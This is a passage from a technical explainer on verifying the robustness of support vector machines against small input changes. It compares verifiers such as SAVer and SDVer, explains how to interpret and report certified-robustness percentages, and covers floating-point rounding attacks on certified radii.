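| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
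|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one square at a time | −9.23 | 12.74 |
| Affine forms, as printed | 0.20 | 3.07 |
| Affine forms, corrected | 0.14 | 3.25 |
| Intervals, after expanding the squares | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| Exact range | 0.89 | 2.35 |

The fourth row comes from multiplying out the squares and collecting terms, which gives roughly −0.065x₁² − 0.028x₁x₂ + 0.069x₂² + 3.33. Plain intervals do better than affine forms on this shorter formula. Such expansion is of limited use, because a degree-2 polynomial in 784 features has 307,720 squares and products, a degree-9 polynomial has far more terms, and the RBF kernel has no finite expansion.

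Neither intervals nor affine forms always give the tighter range. Ranzato and Zanella give another polynomial, (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both features between −1 and 1. Intervals give [−4, 16]. They print [−6, 14] for affine forms, which cannot be right because the polynomial equals 15 at (1, −1). The calculation subtracts one error term from another, but errors from separate approximations may have opposite signs, so their sizes have to be added. This gives [−7, 15]. Since the true score must lie in both ranges, a verifier can run both methods and keep the overlap, here [−4, 15].

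A verifier would be unsound if its code contained either mistake. Ranzato and Zanella's general definition of multiplication uses the true minimum and maximum, and their four-support-vector example adds the error terms correctly, so the mistakes may appear only in the printed examples. An assessor who relies on the software should still test it on small cases with known answers.

### What SAVer proved, and how fast

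Ranzato and Zanella built these methods into SAVer, an open-source program of about 2,500 lines of C. It uses reduced affine forms, which have one unknown per feature and a single extra term for all the accumulated error. Ordinary affine forms gain a new unknown at each nonlinear step, so they could grow very large for an SVM with thousands of support vectors. For the RBF kernel, SAVer replaces the exponential with a straight line and adds the largest gap between the two to the error.

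Interval analysis took a few milliseconds per image on a desktop processor. Reduced affine forms took longer, but at most half a second per image, so 10,000 images would take no more than about 83 minutes. The time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. By comparison, training took up to three hours.

SAVer proved stability for more test images with the RBF kernel than with any other. It proved many more images stable with affine forms than with intervals, although intervals sometimes helped. The share of images proved stable fell as the training set grew, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that more training data usually produces more support vectors, each of which adds to the verifier's error, so the proofs may have become harder even where the SVM had not become easier to attack.

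Ranzato and Zanella also compared their results with published ones for DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. Both sets of tests used the first 100 MNIST test images. The DeepPoly results covered two networks, one with ordinary training and one trained against PGD attacks. Ranzato and Zanella read the DeepPoly figures off charts, so those are approximate.

| δ | SAVer, RBF SVM | SAVer, degree-9 polynomial SVM | DeepPoly, attack-trained network | DeepPoly, ordinary network |
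|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 98.9% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 97.8% | 92% | 25% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

At δ = 0.030, SAVer proved 100% of images stable for the RBF SVM, while DeepPoly proved 10% stable for the ordinary network. The 10% is only a lower bound, because DeepPoly is incomplete and some of the images for which it found no proof may be stable. A better verifier could therefore raise the network's figure, but not the SVM's, which is already at its maximum. Because each column describes a model together with a verifier, these figures don't establish that the network is ten times less robust than the SVM. They show that SAVer could prove much more about these SVMs than DeepPoly could about these networks. Finding out how much of the gap comes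 from the models would require attacks on the networks or a tighter verifier.

The share of inputs proved robust can depend heavily on the verifier. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) checked the same MNIST network with two verifiers. A fast one proved 14% of the inputs robust, and a slower, generally tighter one proved 22%. Together they proved 36%, and the upper bound on the network's robust accuracy was 48%.

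### The Lagrangian dual

Liu and colleagues thought SAVer's approximations lost too much precision on nonlinear kernels. Their verifier, SDVer, treats finding the lowest score as an optimisation problem and calculates a lower bound on that score.

SDVer first rewrites the SVM as a neural network. For a polynomial kernel, the network has one hidden unit per support vector x_i. Each unit computes (x_i·x + c)^d, and the output is the weighted sum of the units plus b. The RBF kernel needs two hidden layers. The first squares the difference between the input and each support vector, feature by feature, and the second adds up the squares for each support vector and applies the exponential. With 784 features and 1,000 support vectors, the first layer has 784,000 units. The network gives the same answers as the SVM but breaks the score into simple steps, joined by equations that make the output of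 one step the input of the next.

The dual method removes those equations and charges a price for breaking them. The one-feature example shows how. Write the score as 2x − z + 0.5, where x and z both lie between 0 and 1 and must be equal. Now drop the requirement that they be equal, and add μ(z − x) to the score, where μ is a number called a multiplier. The new problem is to minimise

2x − z + 0.5 + μ(z − x) = (2 − μ)x + (μ − 1)z + 0.5

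The minimum is easy to find because x and z no longer affect each other. With μ = 0, the minimum is −0.5, the same as interval arithmetic gave. With μ = 1, z drops out and the minimum is 0.5, the exact answer. With μ = 3, it is −0.5 again.

All three are valid lower bounds. The added term is zero whenever x and z are equal, so every genuine input has the same score in both problems. The relaxed problem also includes combinations that no input can produce, which can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The bound is therefore valid for any multiplier, though a bad one makes it weak.

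SDVer uses the same idea with multipliers for every connection in the network. Fixing the multipliers splits the large problem into many small ones, most of which involve a single number. SDVer starts with all multipliers at zero and adjusts them repeatedly to raise the lower bound on the minimum, stopping as soon as the bound is positive. With nonlinear kernels, even the best multipliers may leave the bound below the true minimum, so SDVer, though sound, is incomplete and may fail to prove that an input is robust when it is.

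Two signs in the published method appear to be wrong. The first is in the rule for adjusting the multipliers, which moves them in the direction that lowers the bound. A program that followed this rule would prove less but remain sound. The second is in a formula for some of the small problems, which pairs positive coefficients with the highest allowed values and so gives a maximum where the method needs a minimum. A program that followed this formula could declare unstable inputs stable.

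### How SDVer compared with SAVer

Liu and colleagues tested SDVer only on two-class SVMs. They chose an easy and a hard pair of classes from each dataset: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For each pair they used the first 100 test images. The SVMs classified all of these images correctly except for shirts and coats, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 93%.

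With linear kernels, the two verifiers proved the same share of images stable. Interval arithmetic already gives the exact answer in this case, so no sound verifier could have done better than SAVer. The agreement is some evidence that SDVer's program does not contain the faulty formula. With polynomial kernels, SDVer either matched SAVer or did slightly better, depending on the pair and the degree. With RBF kernels, SDVer proved more images stable on all four pairs. Liu and colleagues call the improvement significant for the two pairs of digits, but show it only in charts.

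This precision takes much more computation. SDVer ran on a graphics card and could make up to 10.35 million adjustments to the multipliers. At a thousand per second, making that many would take almost three hours for one image. Liu and colleagues do not report running times and concede that their method is no faster.

They leave SVMs with more than two classes to future work, but an assessor could run SDVer on each two-class SVM that compares the predicted class with another. For ten digits, nine successful proofs would show that the predicted digit cannot change.

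### Bounding the slope instead

Another kind of proof relies on a limit to how steeply the score can change. If a score of 0.6 can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the class cannot change within a distance of 0.3. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this idea to derive a guarantee for any classifier with a smooth score, including a two-class SVM with a smooth kernel.

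1. Choose a radius R and find an upper limit G on the slope anywhere within R of x.
2. Divide |f(x)| by G. The class cannot change within this distance or within R, whichever is smaller.
3. Try other values of R and keep the best result.

The slope of a linear SVM is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals the exact flipping distance. With a curved boundary, the guarantee is usually smaller than that distance. In the earlier one-feature SVM with γ = 1 and support vectors at 1 and 2, the score at x = 0.9 is 0.69 and the boundary is 0.6 away. The slope is 0.46 at that point but steepens towards the boundary, so the best guarantee is about 0.465.

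For Gaussian kernels, Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for G that covers only L2 distance. It adds up a separate worst case for every pair of training points with non-zero weight, which they describe as quite pessimistic. With 60,000 points there are 3.6 billion ordered pairs. The calculation took so much computing time that, on MNIST, they ran it only for their best settings. The kernel classifiers in that test were trained with a logistic loss, but the formula applies equally to SVMs.

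An L2 guarantee also covers little of an L∞ ball. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.03 is an L2 change of 0.84, so the guaranteed radius must be at least 0.84 to cover every change with δ = 0.03.

A faster version uses one limit for the whole input space. An SVM's score changes by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved in feature space, where ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector there. An RBF SVM is therefore stable over an L2 ball of radius r if |f(x)| is greater than ‖w‖√(2 − 2exp(−γr²)), where the square root is the feature-space distance given earlier. In the one-feature example, ‖w‖ is 1.12 and the guaranteed radius is 0.458, almost as large as the local one. ‖w‖ needs calculating only once, after which each input takes a fraction of a second to check.

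A global limit on a classifier's slope can give much weaker guarantees than a local one, because one steep region anywhere raises the limit for every input. On neural networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantees were up to eight times larger than global ones. One remedy is to keep the slope small during training. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, developed ways to do this for kernel classifiers and a theory for certifying the result.

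### When neither a proof nor an attack succeeds

Pal and colleagues extended SAVer to search for adversarial examples using the final affine form from a failed proof. This form has a coefficient for each feature, which indicates whether raising that feature tends to raise or lower the score. The program moves every feature to the more damaging end of its range and runs the SVM on that input. If the class does not change, the program can cut P(x) in half along the most influential feature and try again on each half.

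They tested SVMs on five datasets about people or communities, using their combined set of numerical and categorical changes. The first number in each cell of this table is the percentage of test inputs proved stable. The second is the percentage for which the search, without any cutting, found no adversarial example.

| Dataset | Linear | Polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 94.9–94.9 | 0.09–71.4 | 89.3–93.0 |
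| Adult (income) | 91.6–91.6 | 0.03–89.5 | 92.2–95.4 |
| German (credit) | 81.5–81.5 | 10.0–76.0 | 0.0–84.0 |
| Health (mortality) | 95.5–99.6 | 0.02–98.7 | 29.4–97.4 |
| Crime (violent crime) | 29.6–58.4 | 39.1–72.9 | 91.0–92.5 |

When the two numbers agree, the assessor knows the exact share. For the polynomial SVM on Health, the true share could be anywhere from 0.02% to 98.7%, so reporting only one of these numbers would make the SVM look either hopeless or excellent. With the RBF kernel, the gap ranges from 1.5 points on Crime to 84 points on German, so a verifier that works well with a kernel on one dataset may be useless with the same kernel on another.

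The gap for the linear SVM on Crime is avoidable because the SVM's score is a sum of separate contributions. A program can find the exact minimum score by choosing the worst value of each numerical feature and the worst category.

The upper numbers may also be too high. Cutting P(x) into pieces as small as 3% of its original size gave similar results, but with pieces of 0.1% the search found substantially more adversarial examples.

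Cutting P(x) into pieces can also make a proof succeed, because P(x) is safe if every piece is safe. Plain intervals failed on the square around (5, 1), but they succeed if the program divides it into a 15 × 15 grid and bounds each of the 225 small squares separately. The features vary less within each piece, so the impossible combinations loosen the bound less. With enough cutting, this method decides any case in which the true minimum is not exactly zero. But there can be too many pieces to check, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. The method suits an SVM with a handful of features, such as a simple patient alarm, much better than one that classifies images.

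For larger SVMs, it makes sense to try fast methods first, as Maleki and Adibi do for neural networks. Their combined method took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower verifier alone, because the faster one had already resolved some of the inputs. One proof from any sound verifier is enough, even if the others fail to find one. An assessor of an RBF SVM could start with attacks and set aside every input for which one succeeds, then run intervals, affine forms and finally SDVer, each on the inputs still undecided.

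## Reading a verified robustness percentage

Verifiers such as SAVer and SDVer check one input at a time, and researchers report the combined results as a percentage, such as "96.7% of the test set is provably robust". That figure doesn't show which inputs the researchers counted, whether the SVM classifies them correctly, or what the verifier found for the other 3.3%. It also covers only inputs that have already been collected, while an assessor wants to know about inputs the SVM has yet to receive.

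### Which inputs the percentage counts

In their main tests, Ranzato and Zanella dropped every image that the SVM misclassified from the full test sets of 10,000 images. That removed 3% of the images for RBF and polynomial kernels and 7% for the linear kernel. Their robustness percentages are therefore shares of the correctly classified images. Multiplying this share by the test accuracy gives certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the SVM classifies correctly and the verifier proves stable. A linear SVM that misclassifies 7% of its test images has a certified accuracy of at most 93%, even if SAVer proves every remaining image stable.

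Liu and colleagues' SDVer instead compares each altered input with the class the SVM predicted for the original, so a misclassified image counts as robust if the SVM gives its altered versions the same wrong class. This made no difference for their digit images, because the SVMs classified all of them correctly. But the linear SVM misclassified 14 of the 100 images of shirts and coats. Suppose a verifier proved 80 of those 100 stable. Certified accuracy would be 66% if all 14 errors were among the 80, and 80% if none were. To calculate it, the reader needs to know how many of the images proved stable were misclassified.

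Both ways of counting hide ordinary errors, most obviously when the allowed change is tiny. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of neural networks designed for certification, points out that every classifier is robust to a change of size zero, so robust accuracy at δ = 0 is the same as test accuracy. An SVM with 7% errors therefore has a certified accuracy of 93% at δ = 0, but both ways of counting give 100% there for any SVM, however inaccurate, apart from tied votes.

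Even the number of inputs can be unclear. In the comparison with DeepPoly, which used the first 100 MNIST test images, the degree-9 polynomial SVM scored 98.9%, 97.8% and 96.7% at different values of δ. These can't be shares of 100 images, which would be whole percentages. They fit a total of 90, 91 or 92, so 8 to 10 images are missing, presumably because the SVM misclassified them. If so, the 96.7% at δ = 0.03 means that 87 to 89 of the original 100 images were both classified correctly and proved stable by SAVer.

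Some percentages count changes to an input rather than test inputs. Under probabilistic robustness, one of several definitions of robustness that Mu and Lim (2025) list in *Get Global Guarantees*, an input counts as robust if the proportion of misclassified points around it is below some tolerance. They note that a single MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. If one in a billion of those fools the classifier, an attacker still has more than 10¹⁹¹ to choose from. A claim that an SVM "withstands 99.9% of changes" may therefore be true of an SVM that is unstable at every test input.

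### Stable answers that are wrong

A classifier that always returns the same class would score 100% on verified robustness. Cullen and colleagues use this case to argue that a certificate alone gives no reason to believe the classifier's answer.

An RBF SVM behaves like a constant classifier when the input is far from all its support vectors. Every kernel value is then close to zero, so the sum over support vectors is also close to zero. This leaves f(x) close to b, and the sign of b determines the class.

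For example, take an RBF SVM for two digits with γ = 0.05, b = 0.4 and weights α_i that add up to 50. An image of random noise, with each pixel between 0 and 1, lies at an L2 distance of about 16 from a typical digit, so each kernel value is about 0.000003. Even after the worst possible change with δ = 0.03, the support vectors together move the score less than 0.001 away from b, so a verifier would easily prove that the SVM assigns this noise to class +1 throughout P(x). With ten digits and one-versus-one voting, each of the 45 SVMs returns the sign of its own b, so the noise gets the same votes throughout P(x).

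Ranzato and Zanella looked for stable mistakes by running SAVer on the perturbation set around each test image that the SVM had misclassified. They checked whether SAVer could prove that every altered version got the same wrong class. They call the share of images for which it could "provable vulnerability". The name is a little confusing, because the SVM's output on these images is stable and already wrong without an attack.

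SAVer proved a much smaller share of misclassified images stable than of correctly classified ones. The SAVer paper concludes that when an SVM is wrong about an image, it is more likely to give similar images different classes than to repeat the same mistake. That is plausible, since errors tend to lie near a boundary, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. With nonlinear kernels, SAVer can fail to prove that a stable image is stable, and it fails most often near a boundary, so some of the unproved mistakes may be stable too. An attack on those images would have shown how many really change class.

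Stable mistakes can be common in harder tasks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a neural network on ImageNet photographs. The network's answer was certified for 70.06% of the images, but both certified and correct for only 56.08% (its certified accuracy), so about one certified answer in five was wrong.

### One SVM, several percentages

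The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor runs an SVM on 1,000 test inputs, attacks every input, and then runs a sound verifier.

| | Proved stable | Flipped by an attack | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 880 | 30 | 20 | 930 |
| Misclassified | 35 | 20 | 15 | 70 |
| Total | 915 | 50 | 35 | 1,000 |

Four people could take four different headlines from this table without making an arithmetical mistake.

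| Headline | Calculation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 915 / 1,000 | Inputs proved stable, whether right or wrong |
| 94.6% | 880 / 930 | Correctly classified inputs proved stable |
| 88.0% | 880 / 1,000 | Certified accuracy |
| 90.0% | 900 / 1,000 | Empirical robust accuracy, correct inputs that survived the attacks |

The 91.5% figure uses SDVer's counting method, and the 94.6% figure uses SAVer's. For a safety decision, the 88.0% figure is usually the most useful, because it includes only inputs for which the SVM's answer is right and stays right when the input is perturbed.

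Leaving out the errors can also reverse a comparison between two SVMs. Suppose a second SVM classifies 970 of the same inputs correctly and the verifier proves 900 of those stable. By SAVer's method it scores 900/970, or 92.8%, which is lower than the score of the SVM in the table, even though it gives correct and provably stable answers for 20 more inputs. Its percentage is lower only because the number of stable answers is divided by a larger number of correct ones.

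An assessor who has only the 91.5% and the test accuracy of 93% can still bound the certified accuracy. At most 70 of the 915 stable inputs can be errors, so certified accuracy is between 84.5% and 91.5%. An exact figure would require the number of stable inputs that are classified correctly, which was not published.

### What the undecided inputs leave open

Robust accuracy, the true share of inputs that the SVM classifies correctly and stably, lies between 88.0% and 90.0% in this example. The lower bound comes from the 880 proofs, and the upper bound comes from the attacks, which showed that 30 of the 930 correct answers are unstable. The remaining 20 correct answers were neither proved stable nor shown to be unstable.

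The inputs outside the proved share include both vulnerable and undecided ones, though people often describe them all as vulnerable. In the table, 30 inputs have a known adversarial example, and 20 are undecided because they have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. Those 20 may all be stable. An incomplete verifier can fail on a stable input, as interval arithmetic did on the two-feature SVM described earlier, or it can run out of time. Treating undecided inputs as failures is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy the SVM, but a report should not list them as successful attacks.

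The two ends of the range are comparable only if they are measured on the same inputs. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), which verifies neural networks, reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack for the same 300 MNIST images and the same 200 CIFAR-10 images. If a team attacked one sample and verified another, the lower bound could exceed the upper bound.

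Mu and Lim doubt that such ranges are much help, because the gap is often large and ranking models by their accuracy under attack may not rank them by true robustness. For SVMs, the usefulness of the range varies. A two-class linear SVM with an L∞ ball has no gap, because the flipping distance is exact, but some of the nonlinear SVMs that Pal and colleagues tested had gaps of more than 80 points. If one SVM's range is 88% to 90% and another's is 80% to 85%, the first is more robust on those inputs. If the second SVM's range is instead 85% to 93%, the ranges overlap, and it is not yet known which SVM is more robust.

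The lower end also depends on the verifier, so an engineer who retrains an SVM and switches from SAVer to SDVer at the same time can't tell how much of an improvement came from the retraining. A report should therefore give the verifier's name and version beside the percentage, which also helps anyone who wants to repeat the work. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a general verification tool, ran one of SAVer's own linear MNIST models through a second verifier and got answers consistent with SAVer's, but they took about 100 times as long. It also notes that SAVer no longer seems to be under active development. An assessor who relies on SAVer should therefore keep a copy of the exact code.

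### From the test set to new inputs

A proof covers the inputs in the perturbation set P(x) for one particular x. If a new input falls outside the sets already checked, no existing proof applies to it, and the percentage is useful only as an estimate of how often a proof would succeed.

No SVM can be stable at every input unless it always gives the same answer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this argument for classifiers in general and adds that proofs at selected points do not establish robustness at all points. An SVM with two classes has a boundary between them, and any input right beside it is unstable, so what matters is how often such inputs occur.

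If the test inputs are independent draws from the same source as the inputs in use, the test result can be used to estimate the share of all inputs from that source that the verifier would prove stable. If it proves 90 of 100 stable, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 82% to 95%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in at least 95% of samples. If the verifier proves all 100 stable, the estimate is 100%, but the true share could be lower. An SVM with a true share of 97% would get a perfect score about one time in 20, so 97% is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

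The published SVM results come from samples about this small. The polynomial SVM scored 96.7% because three images out of about 90 were unproved, which gives an interval from about 91% to 99%. In the same comparison, SAVer proved robustness for 100% of the images with the RBF SVM. If both SVMs were tested on the same images and were equally likely to have a failed proof, all three failures would fall on the same SVM one time in four, so the comparison is too small to show that the RBF SVM is better.

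For the invented SVM, a certified accuracy of 88.0% on 1,000 inputs has a confidence interval from about 86% to 90%. Counting undecided inputs as robust raises the figure to 90.0%, and the upper end of its interval is about 92%. Robust accuracy on new inputs is therefore between about 86% and 92%. A perfect verifier would remove the two points of uncertainty due to undecided inputs, but only more test data can reduce the rest. Estimating certified accuracy to within one percentage point either way would take about 4,000 inputs.

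*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to move from individual certificates to a whole population. If s of m independent inputs have certificates, then with a probability of at least 1 − ψ the share in the population is at least

s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)

The paper multiplies this by a further factor because its individual guarantees are probabilistic, but that factor is 1 when each input has a strict proof. For 880 of 1,000 inputs and ψ = 0.05, the formula gives 83.7%, about two points below the lower end of the interval above. The formula is easy to calculate and always valid for independent samples, but it gives a lower bound than the data require.

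Test images from the same person may not be independent. Suppose the 100 test images come from ten people who each wrote ten digits. If one person's writing is hard to classify, all ten of that person's images may fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same writer, the 100 images carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval around 90% widens to roughly 73% to 97%. The same problem arises in medical data when several scans come from one patient. An assessor should therefore count writers or patients as well as images.

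### Rare failures and guarantees for a population

Some safety requirements allow only very rare failures. If a test of n independent inputs finds no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at this confidence level therefore takes about three million inputs with no failures. At half a second each, the longest SAVer needed for an image, the proofs would take about 17 days on one processor. Collecting three million independent inputs would usually be harder. Checking stability requires no labels, because the verifier uses only the predicted class, but measuring certified accuracy requires a correct label for every input.

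*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) presents a guarantee that covers many levels of robustness at once.

1. Draw independent inputs from the source that the guarantee will cover.
2. For each input, record the classifier's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input with a different answer.
3. For each confidence level, find the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that much confidence.

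In one version, a sample of 31,635 inputs is enough to guarantee that fewer than 5% of inputs at or above a given confidence level can have their classification flipped within the distance found for that level. The guarantee covers every confidence level that enough sampled inputs reach, and the chance of drawing a sample for which it is false is at most 1%. Lowering the 5% to 1% and covering confidence levels that fewer inputs reach takes 989,534 inputs. These numbers do not depend on the number of input features or the type of classifier, so they would also apply to SVMs.

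Covering every level at once takes a much larger sample than testing a single distance chosen in advance. With a single distance, the assessor would need only about 46,000 inputs to limit failures to the same rate, one in 10,000 inputs, at 99% confidence. The method is unnecessary for a two-class linear SVM when the classifier's confidence is measured by the size of its score, because the flipping distance formula already relates score to distance. It would be more useful for an RBF SVM, although the assessor would have to run a verifier at several values of δ for every input.

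Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 neural networks. In 211 of 230 runs, their checks on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. They produced the large samples by adding noise to held-out images, and they suspect that the difference between noisy and real images explains some of the other 19 runs. In one group of networks, five of the six failures came from the same set of held-out images. The runs with 989,534 inputs also used PGD attacks to measure distance. An attack can overestimate distance, so the guarantee in those runs covers what PGD would find on new inputs, not what every attacker could find.

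Zargarbashi and colleagues replace a certificate that takes a lot of computation with a quick test that gives a different kind of guarantee. They set the test's threshold on a calibration sample. In their ImageNet experiment, the threshold ensures that on average at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their class. The measured rate was 2.29%. The limit holds on average over calibration samples, so the rate can exceed 5% if the sample is unlucky. The limit also doesn't apply separately to each class or group. If a class makes up 10% of inputs, half of its inputs could wrongly pass while the overall rate stays at 5%.

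An ordinary robustness percentage can hide differences between classes. With the same δ, Liu and colleagues' verifiers proved a smaller share of images stable for 4s and 9s than for 0s and 1s. A single average over all ten digits would not show the lower result for 4s and 9s, which is the only one that matters to an attacker who wants to turn a 4 into a 9.

### Test sets that people have used before

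A confidence interval is reliable only if nobody used the test inputs to choose the SVM. Suppose a team trains 20 SVMs with different settings, verifies each on the same 100 inputs and reports the best. If every SVM has a true proved share of 90%, each has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more. The chance that at least one does so is about 69% if their results are independent. An SVM that scores 95% would have an interval from about 89% to 98%, centred above the true 90%. SVMs tested on the same inputs tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

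Public datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers were still using MNIST after two decades and more than 30,000 citations. Its standard test set contains 10,000 of the original 60,000 test images, and the other 50,000 were not distributed for years.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed those missing digits and used them to check how 25 years of test-set reuse had affected published results. Published error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of classifiers was broadly reliable. They attribute this to researchers comparing classifiers on the same digits, so an unusually easy or hard set affects all of them. The finding is reassuring about test accuracy but is weaker evidence about robustness percentages, which they did not measure and which often come from only 100 images. They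 also traced every digit to its writer, so anyone verifying an SVM on MNIST can now check how many writers a sample contains.

An assessor of a real system can avoid the problem by setting aside a test set before training and verifying only the final SVM on it. If the engineers change the SVM because of the result, the next version needs new test inputs.

### When the inputs in use are different

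A verified robustness percentage may no longer describe the inputs an SVM receives if those inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their vocabulary. The old proofs remain true, because they concern particular inputs and an SVM that hasn't changed.

One way to measure such a change is total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old source and its probability under the new one. If that distance is Λ, the share of inputs that a verifier can prove stable changes by at most Λ. If the old share was 88% and Λ = 0.05, the new share is at least 83%. For example, if 5% of images now come from a scanner on which every proof fails, and the rest are like the old ones, the share falls to 0.95 × 88%, or 83.6%.

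Guarantees about a small group of inputs are more fragile. Blohm and colleagues proved that, under a shift of Λ, the limit on failures among confident inputs becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

where ε is the limit on failures as a share of all inputs and p is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the confidence level. In their smaller version ε is 0.0025 and p is 0.05, which gives the 5% limit mentioned above. A shift of only 0.01 raises it to 31%, and a shift of 0.02 raises it to 75%.

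These formulas need a value for Λ, which is hard to estimate when inputs have hundreds of features. In practice, an assessor can instead verify a fresh sample from the new source and check whether the proved share has changed. This works for gradual or accidental changes but not against an attacker, who can wait until the assessor has finished and then choose inputs unlike any in the sample.

### An attacker who picks the starting input

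A proved share of 96.7% means that an input picked at random has a 96.7% chance of being proved robust. Many attackers can improve their odds by trying several inputs. A malware author, for example, may have dozens of programs to disguise and need only one to get past the detector.

If 96.7% of inputs have proofs, the chance that 50 independently chosen inputs all have one is 0.967⁵⁰, or about 19%. The chance that at least one has no proof is therefore about 81%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require proofs for 99.98% of inputs.

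The 81% is the highest possible success rate for an attacker who starts from 50 correctly classified, independently drawn inputs and stays within P(x). The actual rate may be lower because an input without a proof may still be stable, meaning that no change within P(x) flips its classification. If every unproved input is stable, the success rate is zero. If one input in 100 is unstable, the chance that 50 inputs include at least one unstable input is about 39%, and the attacker still has to find the change that flips it.

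An attacker who can see which inputs have proofs can skip those inputs when searching for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can guide attacks in this way and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. An assessor can still publish the totals while keeping the results for individual inputs private.

A percentage like SAVer's also leaves out the test set attack described earlier, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs. If the SVM has a 7% error rate, as in the invented example, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of 50 such inputs is about 97%. A score of 94.6% on the correctly classified inputs doesn't measure this risk.

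The overall percentage is less informative when the attacker cannot choose the input. Somebody who wants to falsify one patient's result has to start from that patient's data, and the percentage is only a prior estimate of how likely the verifier is to prove the SVM stable for those data. The assessor can replace this estimate by running the verifier on the patient's data, provided they are still unaltered.

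### What a complete report states

Cullen and colleagues want authors to tie each claim to a threat model, a limit on the change and a data distribution. For an SVM, a reader needs the following to interpret the percentage or calculate a different one:

- the exact SVM, including its kernel, settings and preprocessing, and how it breaks tied votes
- the perturbation set P(x), with units and any clipping to valid values
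- where the test inputs came from, how the authors selected them, and how many separate people, devices or files they represent
- whether anyone used those inputs to train, tune or choose the SVM
- the number of correct and misclassified inputs, each split into proved stable, flipped and undecided
- the verifier's name, version, settings and time limit, and whether it is sound and complete for this kernel
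- the attacks behind the flipped count, run on the same inputs as the verifier
- certified accuracy with a confidence interval, and the method used to calculate it
- the same counts for each class and for any group that a failure would harm more than others
- the population to which the authors apply the result, and any known differences between it and the test set
- how many starting inputs an attacker could try, and whether the attacker can choose them

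## From the verified model to the system in use

A verifier proves a property of the SVM's mathematical formula and its numerical inputs. The device runs a program that rounds those inputs, which come through sensors and preprocessing software that the proof doesn't cover. Someone may also have altered the data used to train the SVM. An assessor has to check each of these steps before applying the proof to the device.

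### Rounding inside a certified radius

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, and the 32-bit format about 7. Suppose a computer kept only three. If a linear SVM with w = (1, 1) gives an input a score of 1, the exact L2 flipping distance is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The computer rounds √2 to 1.41 and then 1/1.41 to 0.709, which it certifies as the radius. A change of length 0.708 straight towards the boundary flips the answer, even though it lies inside the certified radius.

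Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this into an attack that exploits floating-point arithmetic. For a linear SVM, the attack moves the input along the weight vector w to the edge of the computed radius. It then searches thousands of neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the class while its measured distance from the original input stays within the radius. In their weaker threat model, ordinary software measures this distance, and rounding can make it look shorter than it is. In the stronger model, an attack counts only if an upper bound on the true distance is within the radius.

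In one experiment, researchers trained a linear SVM on each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits and tried 5,000 neighbouring values per test image. In the weaker threat model, the attack worked on at least one image for 44 of the 45 SVMs, and on up to 23.24% of the images for a single SVM. In the stronger threat model, it worked for 11 SVMs, and on at most 0.16% of the images for any of them. All these rates should have been zero, because the robustness formula for a linear SVM is exact.

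These attacks disprove the stated guarantee, but they hardly make the SVM less safe. In one MNIST example, the certified radius was wrong in the 13th decimal place. An attacker who has to save the image in whole grey levels is very unlikely to produce a change that falls between the true and certified radii. A change just outside the true radius is also no more dangerous than it would be with a correct certificate.

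Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is unsafe, whatever the size of the margin. They built a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, although this was a tiny fraction of the radius, which was above 10¹⁶. A percentage margin can also fail when large numbers cancel. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so if terms of that size cancel to leave a score of 0.001, rounding alone can change the score's sign.

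Their remedy is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up. In the three-digit example, the length of w lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius is at least 1/1.42, which rounds down to 0.704, safely below 0.7071. With this method, the attack's success rate on randomly generated linear classifiers fell to zero in both the weaker model (from about 50%) and the stronger one (from about 5%). They did not repeat the test on the SVMs.

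### The order in which the device adds

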